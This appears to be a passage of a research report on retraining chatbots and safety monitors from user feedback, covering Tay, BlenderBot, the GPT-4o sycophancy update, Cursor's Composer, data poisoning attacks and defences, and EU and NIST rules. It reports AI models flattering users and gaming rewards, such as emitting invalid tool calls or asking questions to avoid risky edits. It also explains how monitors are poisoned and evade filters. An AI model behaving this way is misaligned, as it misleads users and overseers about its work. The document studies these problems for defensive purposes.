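On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American and talked to people on Twitter and two messaging apps. Within 16 hours it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, including some that were racist or denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline. Ingram (2016) quoted the company's explanation in Fortune, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

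Much of Tay's worst output came from users typing "repeat after me", a command that let anyone make it post a sentence of their choice. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed, as flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* points out. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the timing from posts on the message board 4chan. Users there started baiting Tay at 11:00, with little success for almost six hours. At 16:50 someone stumbled on the command, and five minutes later another user posted instructions for it.

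The blog's author first wrote that Tay had absorbed the repeated phrases and reused them, but withdrew the claim after finding no evidence for it. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, still treats the case as poisoning. According to the entry, users skewed Tay's data with the command, and Tay later repeated the abuse unprompted to innocent people. Tay certainly posted some offensive tweets without the command. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". But a chatbot could also produce that sentence from the text it was trained on before release. Settling the question would require Tay's code or training logs, which the blog's author did not have.

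If Tay did learn from users, it learned from ordinary traffic, without flags or ratings. Tay is weak evidence about retraining, because a bot that repeats abuse on command harms its next version only if someone trains that version on the output.

A hobbyist's comment quoted on the same blog is more informative, though only an anecdote. The hobbyist's chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after launch, apparently because of one abusive user found in the logs. The hobbyist left it running, and after several months of other conversations the remarks were less common but had not stopped.

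### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 as a chatbot that would learn from the public, and its researchers knew what had happened to Tay. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explained in *BlenderBot 3* that they would train the model in large batches, so nothing a user typed would change the live model immediately. Users could rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and give a reason for a thumbs-down. The team also planned to filter out data from hostile users.

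*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested how well such filtering works. The researchers took real messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each of a set of imaginary users. Half the users were "helpers", whose labels were correct, and half were "trolls", who in the standard case reversed 80% of their labels. The researchers then trained a small safety classifier on 200 of these messages.

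They looked for trolls by dividing the data into parts and checking the labels in each part against a classifier trained on the others. One method dropped every message where the user's label differed from the classifier's. A second also dropped all messages from any user whose labels differed too often.

A company can't tell from a single disagreement whether the classifier or the user is wrong, so it helps to look at each user's messages together. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time. It will disagree with a helper on about one in ten messages and with a standard troll on about seven in ten, so the company can easily tell these two users apart.

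The table gives the final classifier's error rate with different kinds of troll. The last column shows what a perfect filter would achieve.

| Users in the training data | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user and message | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Half reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Half label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
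| Half label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Half send only disguised abuse, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

The user and message filters worked well except in the last row, where both made things worse. Ju and colleagues call the users in that row "gaslight trolls". They suspect the filters failed because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of this kind of abuse. Spammers who mark their own spam as legitimate do much the same thing, as does a company that treats every unflagged message as harmless.

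Against standard trolls, the filter found 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of what it removed was troll data. It also depends on people keeping the same account, since someone who opened a new account for every message would leave no pattern to find.

The researchers also tried a version of the user-based method on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's first users. It identified poor-quality messages better than a method that assessed each message separately. The researchers did not train a new model on the filtered data, and they left open whether errors would grow or correct themselves over repeated rounds.

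### What BlenderBot learned

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the retrained chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. The researchers analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. In roughly a quarter of them, the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages, which they took as a sign of a hostile user.

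Crowdworkers checked the users' flags, with three people judging each reply and the majority deciding. They judged 46% of the 2,272 replies flagged as inappropriate to be good, along with 53% of the sampled replies flagged as nonsensical. Hostile users were not much worse at flagging than others, since half of the replies they flagged as inappropriate were judged good, compared with 44% for everyone else.

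How unreliable this makes the flags depends on how many reviewers must agree with them, so a company has to choose that number before it can estimate how many of its flags are false. In an earlier check by Shuster and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes, but a single crowdworker's dislike was enough to count as agreement, and the replies came from a smaller model.

The researchers next trained a reward model to judge whether a reply was good. Trained on 94,000 user ratings, it was 80.7% accurate, or 82.0% after they filtered out unreliable users. Trained on 23,000 crowdworker labels, it was 88.8% accurate, and training on both together raised this to 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworker labels because accuracy was measured by agreement with other crowdworkers, but it suggests that a modest number of paid labels can be more useful than a large number of user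 ratings.

The reward model labelled replies from the traffic as a whole, most of which nobody had rated, and the full-size chatbot learned to produce more good replies and fewer bad ones. An updated safety classifier helped with the labelling, and the team discarded positive examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of replies good, up from 85.3%, in a test that used only conversations that seemed safe.

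On a smaller version of the chatbot, the team compared ways of teaching it to handle hostile conversations:

| Training | Replies the reward model rated good | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad replies | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| The same, plus one stock refusal | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, plus varied refusals | 87.7% | 99.4% |
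| The same, plus varied refusals and examples of when not to refuse | 90.4% | 99.6% |

Learning from good and bad replies improved the model's conversation but not its safety. When the team replaced unsafe replies with one stock refusal, the model changed the subject far too often, even in harmless conversations. Penalising refusals in safe conversations solved this. The same balance of examples mattered in the experiments on over-refusal, but here the data came from a live chatbot.

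However, the safety figures warrant some caution because the same classifier picked out the unsafe replies for training and judged the results. Any kind of unsafe reply it overlooked would count as safe in both training and evaluation.

That classifier was a monitor retrained on deployment data. Its F1 on deployment data rose from 51 to 98. The old score was bound to be low because the old classifier had been running during the deployment, so the unsafe replies that reached users were the ones it had missed. Xu and colleagues wrote that safety on the standard public datasets was unaffected. This was true for three of the four, but on the fourth, a collection of deliberately difficult messages, F1 fell from 86 to 79, even though those messages were still in the training data.

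### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on different qualities, such as correctness or safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

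OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how that can happen. Someone asks what ChatGPT thinks of a plan to put all their savings into a café. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. Users' ratings favour flattery, with 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If ratings have a weight of w, the total reward is:

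(1 − w) · primary score + w · rating score

With w = 0.25, the candid answer scores higher, 0.73 to 0.60. With w = 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Two changes that each raised the weight by 0.25 could therefore pass when engineers tested them separately, yet make the flattering answer score higher when combined. OpenAI reported that the changes had looked beneficial individually. It also mentioned ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats as a possible contributor in some cases, and called all this an early assessment. It published no weights and no version trained without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

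The update went through the usual checks. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. This was poor evidence because the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to win approval will do well on those.

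Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company chose the good quantitative results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. It did not promise to stop training on ratings, which it still described as often useful.

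Williams and colleagues had produced a similar change with simulated users a few months earlier. ChatGPT's users were real, and nobody needed to attack the system or rate responses dishonestly for it to go wrong. The damage was quickly visible because it affected so many conversations. A model that flattered only a small group of vulnerable users, like the one in the Williams experiment, might have stayed in use much longer.

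### A coding assistant retrained every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent called Composer, which reads a project, runs commands and edits files. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer on users' reactions with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to do whatever earns a higher reward. The company had already used the method for Tab, its code-completion feature.

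Each round begins with billions of tokens of traffic from the current version of Composer. Software in the editor records how users respond to the agent's work and converts this into rewards, so users don't have to rate anything. Cursor then adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests to check the new version for significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours.

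The main reason to train on real users is that people are hard to simulate. Companies usually train coding agents on artificial tasks, where they can reproduce the computer accurately but not the person giving the instructions. Speed matters because Cursor wants each version to learn from its own behaviour. Jackson and colleagues say that rewards earned by an older version would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. This leaves little room for older data, which had a stabilising effect in work by Farina and Perdomo and by Adam and colleagues. Those results were for other kinds of training, so they don't show that Cursor is wrong, but learning from each version's own behaviour does conflict with keeping older data for stability.

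At full speed, Cursor could release 33 versions in a week. If each release lost 1%, the losses would compound to 28%. Cursor does not publish how large a regression it tolerates.

Cursor's coding model, Composer, has to write a tool call in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. As a result, Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it wasn't penalized for failing when the example was discarded.

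Suppose that a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and that the chance of success is s. The average reward for an honest attempt is:

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

A discarded example has no effect on training, so it is worth 0. An honest attempt is worth less than that whenever s, its chance of success, is below one half. At a 20% chance it is worth −0.6, so the broken call is the better choice. Training never rewards the broken call directly, but it makes failed attempts less likely, so the broken call becomes more likely by comparison.

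Cursor solved this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In the same calculation, a broken call is now worth −1, so an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

**Questions in place of edits.** Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and a bad edit could lower that reward. Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. Because of a quirk in the reward, this incentive never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply without intervention. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the behaviour stabilised, but it does not explain what it changed.

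This flaw is harder to correct than the first because questions are often useful, whereas broken tool calls never are. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and if the penalty for asking is too high, the agent will guess. Companies face the same difficulty with refusals, which also let a model avoid the risk of a bad answer.

### Whether real users expose the problem

Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no starting values or margins of error, and none of the three figures measures safety. The first is also open to the flaw just described, because an agent can raise it by making only easy edits and asking questions about the rest. Cursor does not report the share of tasks completed, which would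 help rule this out.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting the reward is a bigger risk when a model is trained on live traffic, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users react badly when their work isn't done, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

Federico Cassano, who led research on Cursor's Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when its environment is simulated and then tries tricks to raise its reward. Cursor trained the later Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2, and Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that this led to new cases of reward exploitation.

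The two flaws in Composer's training are less reassuring. Users who got a broken tool call presumably didn't like it, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their reactions could not correct the model. Cursor noticed the second problem because it was tracking the rate of edits. In both cases, engineers could find useful evidence if they looked for it, while the training process was making things worse.

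The argument also holds only if, as Cursor says, the reward "truly captures what users want". Users can judge only what they notice. Most would notice that the agent had stopped editing files, but many would miss a skipped security check, the kind of flaw a model learned from poisoned votes in *LLM Hypnosis*. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery and, on average, seem to have rewarded it. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result, and thinks this will make feedback rarer but clearer. Longer runs will also leave more steps that no user checks.

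### Rules about which data count

The rule about invalid calls was part of the reward, though Cursor's engineers probably thought of it as data preparation. An output excluded from the training data effectively gets a reward of zero, which is better than a penalty. The same is true of any rule that decides which deployment data count, and reinforcement learning can find ways to exploit such a rule.

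In Cursor's loop, the served model's behaviour, rather than a monitor, determined which cases were missing from the data. Training favoured behaviour that kept the model's failures out of the data, so more cases could go missing with each round, even if users' requests stayed the same.

Rules based on flags could have this effect too. Suppose a company leaves flagged conversations out of its reward training to avoid teaching the model anything harmful. On a difficult task, an answer that happens to trigger the monitor would not be penalised for failing, and such answers could become more common. If the company instead penalises only flagged conversations, the model gains from bad behaviour that the monitor misses. This is roughly what happened in Williams and colleagues' booking task.

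A monitor trained on fixed labels is less exposed to this, because nothing rewards it for influencing which examples reach the next round. People who want to influence the monitor do have a reason to affect that selection. Under the filter Ju and colleagues tested, a troll who reverses two labels in ten would disagree with a 90% accurate classifier only about 26% of the time. A threshold strict enough to exclude that troll would also exclude many helpers, since about one in four would disagree with the classifier at least twice in ten messages.

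## Tests of safeguards for the retraining step

Besides filtering out hostile users, a company can protect the retraining loop by changing which conversations it labels, correcting labels later, testing examples before training on them, measuring what the monitor misses, and holding back a bad version. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, mostly on small models. Others are established practice at companies that have published no figures on how well they work.

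### Choosing what to label

An attacker who knows that a company labels only the inputs its model is least certain about can create inputs that will be selected, as Müller and Böttinger did with images. This is harder if the company selects some inputs by another rule. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, tested a mixture of selection rules on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 5s from 6s. The classifier started with ten labelled images, and more were labelled one at a time from a pool of 190.

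Before each request, the attacker added an artificial image to the pool. The attacker knew everything the learner knew and chose an image that lay exactly on the classifier's boundary between the two digits and would teach it as little as possible. Some of these images looked like a 5 and a 6 on top of each other. The labels came from a classifier trained on the whole dataset, so the attack did not depend on careless labelling.

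When the learner always requested a label for the image it was least certain about, it chose the attacker's image every time and learned much more slowly. Without an attacker, this rule performed best. In the mixed strategy, with probability p the learner picked the image expected to improve the classifier most, and otherwise it picked the one it was least certain about. At p = 0.75, the attacker could count on having its image chosen for only about a quarter of the labels, and the error rate fell quickly and steadily. Without an attacker, the value of p made little difference.

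Finding the most helpful example requires retraining the classifier on every candidate, which is impractical for a large monitor. Miller and colleagues also suggest using random picks for that part of the mixture. Random selection on its own did well under attack but poorly without one. A company could most simply label some random traffic alongside the flagged messages. This dilutes planted messages but doesn't remove them, and the random traffic can also serve as an audit sample.

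### Limits on each account

Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A company can cap the number of examples it takes from each account, or give each additional example from the same account less weight.

If the cap is ten examples per account, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages from one account gets ten of them into the training set, but one who spreads them over 100 accounts gets all 1,000 in. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the company checks new accounts. Bursztein notes that limits on how much each account can do have helped create very active black markets in accounts and addresses.

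In the *WAPP* firewall study, a cap on requests per internet address made no difference in any of the tests, and the researchers leave it off by default.

### Requiring evidence from many sources

The firewall researchers also tested six other signals for deciding what to learn from live traffic. Two discard requests that the existing firewall flagged or the website did not accept. Three set minimums for the evidence behind each new rule, at 50 internet addresses, 50 requests and a spread of 12 hours. The sixth, a frequency floor, lets a rule accept a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values seen.

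The researchers learned rules from 1,080 clean requests and 116 poisoned ones. Without any filter, 8 of the 11 rules accepted at least one attack, and 35% of the test attacks got through. With all seven signals switched on, one rule in nine accepted an attack, and 9% of the attacks got through. The study's combined score for resistance to poisoning rose from 53% to 90%.

Most of the improvement came from the frequency floor, not from judging the sources. On its own, the requirement for 50 addresses raised the score only to 57%, while the frequency floor raised it to 74%. A simulated attacker could meet the source requirements by spreading poisoned inputs over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours. The floor still stopped that attack, but it has no obvious equivalent for a monitor that reads ordinary language. In one test, the floor also produced a rule that blocked every legitimate comment,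 because even commas appear in fewer than 90% of comments.

The source requirements are easier to copy. A company could refuse to train on a new kind of message until it had arrived from many unrelated accounts. But this would also delay training on genuine attacks that only one person has discovered and on rare harmless requests. *TraceGuard* (2026), which tests a filter for poisoned training data, warns that filtering may remove legitimate examples from some sources more often than from others. If the filter removes toxicologists' questions because they are unusual, the next monitor will be trained on fewer of them.

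### Labels that users overturned

Successful appeals can identify wrong labels with little extra work, but somebody has to use them to correct the data. After the Colombian police cartoon stayed in an image bank despite 210 successful appeals, Meta described a feature called an "appeals circuit breaker". When a few appeals against a group of matching images succeed, and they make up a reasonable share of all appeals, the software stops enforcing the bank entry they match until staff review it again. Staff can then move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which prevents later false positives.

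Meta says its teams remove entries with a high rate of appeals from some of its established banks within 48 hours. Other teams were still building such tools when Meta last updated its account in 2023. Meta did not give the numbers that trigger a pause. If the trigger were five successful appeals and a success rate above 50%, the cartoon would probably have been paused before its tenth appeal.

To do the same for a monitor, a company has to record which conversation each training example came from. When the owner of the cleaning firm wins her appeal, the company can then remove or relabel all thousand paraphrases of her request and add the original to its reference test set as a harmless case. Without those records, it can correct only the original conversation.

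Appeals reveal only the false positives that someone contests. Attackers can appeal too, so a company that relabels automatically after a few complaints gives them another way to change the training data. Meta's circuit breaker leads to a second human review, which should make such manipulation harder. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, so it is unknown whether the circuit breaker has reduced errors.

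### Testing each example before training

Correcting labels does not help against poison that reviewers labelled correctly. For their spam filter, Nelson and colleagues proposed checking whether each new email makes the filter worse, a method they called Reject On Negative Impact:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train the filter on the 20 messages, then again with the new email added.
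3. Count how many more test messages the filter gets wrong with the new email.
4. Do this five times with fresh draws and take the average.
5. Leave the new email out of training if it does significant damage.

The training sets are small because one bad message among 10,000 might have no measurable effect. The researchers tried the method on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of their dictionary attack, each repeated 15 times. It caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Nelson and colleagues called these experiments preliminary, and the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is narrow enough that other mail could fall within it.

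The method could not distinguish the targeted attack from ordinary spam, because that attack damages the filter's handling of one future email, such as a rival's bid, and the test messages contain nothing like that email. The method would also miss a thousand mislabelled safety leaflets if the trusted test data contained no leaflets. Testing examples one at a time can also miss poisoned examples that do harm only in large numbers.

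The computation required is another obstacle. Checking 10,000 flagged messages with five trials each would take at least 50,000 extra training runs. That is easy for a filter that counts words and may be manageable for a linear probe, but not for a monitor built on a large language model. A company could test batches instead of single messages, but it would have to either discard good examples along with the bad or search each failed batch for the cause.

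Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack messages in the training mail and adjusting the filter's thresholds after training, on the theory that a dictionary attack raises the scores of all messages but preserves their ranking. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, it marked almost all real spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

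### Attackers who know about the filter

These tests need data that the company can trust. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a review of defences by Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), separates cases where the original training set was clean from harder ones where it already contains poisoned data and nobody can identify a clean part. A company that has retrained on flagged inputs for two years may well face the harder case. Keeping a dated copy of the data from before this retraining began would help, although that copy will contain no recent attacks.

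The same review notes that quite a few papers have defeated defences with attacks designed specifically against them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang titled a 2022 paper on this problem *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (cited in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, 2025).

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a newer poisoning attack survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Even a company that knew exactly how they had inserted the poison could not filter it out. The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through seemingly unrelated text, so it is probably more dangerous to a served model trained on model-written answers than to a monitor trained on what users typed. Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the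 model's internals and auditing its behaviour after training, in addition to filtering the data.

### Audit samples

None of these filters tells a company how many attacks its monitor missed. For that it needs an audit sample of unflagged traffic.

Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 messages in a month and leaves another 1,000,000 unflagged. Reviewers find that 8,000 of the flagged messages are harmful. They then read 1,000 of the unflagged messages, chosen at random, and find three harmful ones. At that rate, the monitor would have missed about 3,000 harmful messages and detected about 8,000 of 11,000, or 73%.

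Three cases give only a rough estimate of how many messages the monitor missed. A sample of 1,000 would contain three or more missed messages about 2% of the time if the monitor had missed only 600 in total, and three or fewer about 2% of the time if it had missed 8,800. Statisticians usually treat any total between such limits as plausible. The table applies the same method to two other results.

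| Unflagged messages read | Harmful ones found | Estimated misses | Plausible misses | Plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3,700 | 68% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 600 to 8,800 | 48% to 93% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 3,000 | 2,000 to 4,300 | 65% to 80% |

Even if a sample contains no harmful messages, the monitor may therefore have missed thousands. Small samples also make it hard to detect change. If the next month's audit found six harmful messages instead of three, the monitor might have become much worse, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. Reading 10,000 messages gives a much more useful answer but doubles the reviewers' work.

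Companies can try to save effort by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 50,000 of 1 million unflagged messages fall in this borderline group, and reviewers read 500 of them and 500 of the other 950,000. They will probably get a good estimate for the borderline group. But if they find nothing harmful in the other 500, several thousand harmful messages could still remain among the 950,000. Attacks that the monitor gives very low scores are the most likely to be new, and only a large random sample will find them reliably.

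Reviewers' mistakes matter more in the sample of unflagged messages than in the flagged queue. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.3% of harmless messages as harmful, they will report about three attacks in 1,000 harmless messages. A second reviewer should check every harmful label in the sample without seeing the monitor's score. Reviewers will also overlook some well-disguised attacks, so the true number of misses will be higher than the estimate.

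Privacy rules can bias the sample too. Under terms like Anthropic's, a company may train on flagged chats from users who opted out of training, but not on their unflagged ones. If it also leaves these users out of its audits, the audits won't measure what the monitor misses in their conversations.

### Comparing versions before release

A company can still decide not to use a new monitor after training it. Bursztein recommends testing every new classifier on a reference test set, or "golden dataset", before launch. The set is useful only if its cases resemble real traffic.

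In *WAPP*, a test with only artificial harmless values would have missed a firewall rule's false positives. *WAPP* scored each rule by the amount of evidence behind it, and rules with a score of 0.77 blocked none of 108 artificial harmless values. But when tested on 43 more realistic usernames, some with separator characters, a username rule with the same score blocked 28 of them. Lowering the frequency floor from 90% to 10% removed all of these false positives, and the rule still blocked all 13 real attacks.

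Test cases drawn from flagged conversations should be checked more carefully than ordinary training examples, because poisoned test cases let a bad rule through in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*.

Bursztein also suggests running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic while only the old one makes decisions. The total number of flags is a poor basis for comparing them because it can hide large changes. If the old classifier flags 1,000 messages and the new one flags 1,050, but only 700 of the messages are the same, the new classifier has dropped 300 flags and added 350. Reviewers can read those 650 messages in a few days and see which kinds of conversation the change affects. They won't see attacks that both classifiers missed, so the comparison does not replace an audit.

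A monitor may slowly get worse even though each new version passes a comparison with its predecessor. Twenty releases that each lose 1% add up to a loss of 18%, and an attacker who poisons the data gradually, as in the "Boiling Frog" attack, can exploit this decline. A company can prevent it by also comparing each version with a fixed one. If no version may fall more than 5% below the original, the sixth of those twenty releases fails.

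A company still needs to compare each new monitor with the version before it. Suppose the original monitor caught 80% of the attacks in the test set and later versions reached 95%. A new version that catches 82% is better than the original, but it has lost 13 percentage points since the last release. The old test cases should also stay fixed, with new attacks in a separate part of the set. Otherwise the company can't tell whether a score changed because of the monitor or because of the test.

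If a bad version gets through anyway, the company can restore the old one. This is usually quick for a monitor, but a linear probe works only with the served model it was trained on, so the company may have to restore both. The examples that caused the problem will still be in the training set, along with whatever the bad version flagged while it was live, and the next round of training will bring the problem back unless someone removes them. This is another reason to record which examples went into each version.

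### The cost in speed

Companies retrain on flagged attacks because it is fast. Peng and colleagues needed only one example of a new jailbreak to block most of its variants. A rule that requires 50 sources would have rejected that example. The attack also keeps working during any delay. Even a 12-hour wait is longer than two of Cursor's five-hour training cycles, and reviewing appeals or running two versions side by side would take more time.

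One compromise is to separate the emergency response from the training. The company could block a new attack at once with a narrow temporary rule that expires after, say, two weeks, and add the examples to the permanent training set only after they pass the slower checks. Planted messages could still trigger a temporary rule, but the damage would end when the rule expired and would not affect later versions. Peng and colleagues found that text-matching rules did noticeably worse than a retrained monitor against variants, so the company would lose some protection until it retrained.

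### European law and the NIST taxonomy

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or minimise the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. A separate paragraph requires protection against data poisoning "where appropriate".

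These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They will cover systems already on the market by then only if the design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change. An ordinary chatbot and its monitor probably fall outside Article 15 unless somebody offers them for a high-risk use.

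Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, take Article 15's clause on feedback loops to cover online learning, in which a model updates continuously as data arrive. They think models trained once on a fixed dataset may still have to deal with such loops, because the article also requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. A monitor retrained every month falls between these cases, because each version learns from a fixed dataset but the product keeps learning from its own flags.

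The Act does not define "consistent". Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a measure such as accuracy could count as consistent performance. But a monitor that loses 1% with each release has very low variance over two or three releases, so a regulator who adopted this measure would have to apply it over a long period. They also point out that the Act covers accidental errors and deliberate attacks in different paragraphs, and explicitly requires organisational measures only for accidental errors. Errors and attacks can look identical in a retraining loop, since a misleading safety leaflet does the same damage whether a cleaner or an attacker wrote it. Several safeguards that work against both, such as second reviews and appeals, are organisational.

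NIST (2025), the American standards institute, has published a non-binding taxonomy of attacks and defences. It distinguishes availability poisoning, which makes a model worse in general, from targeted poisoning, which changes its answers for a few chosen inputs, and backdoors, which need a trigger. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is an example of availability poisoning. NIST says that such attacks usually show up in standard performance measures, but calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". It adds that filters for backdoored training data work better when the attacker supplies a relatively large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy.

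NIST also describes a loop in industrial plants that is much like a monitor's. Operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal operation because the plant's signals drift over time. An attacker can use the retraining period to imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor, so that the detector later accepts them as normal. NIST suggests access controls, data filtering and records of where the data came from as defences against targeted poisoning. Access controls do little for a retraining loop that takes its examples from the public, but a company with good records could at least find everything a suspicious account had contributed.
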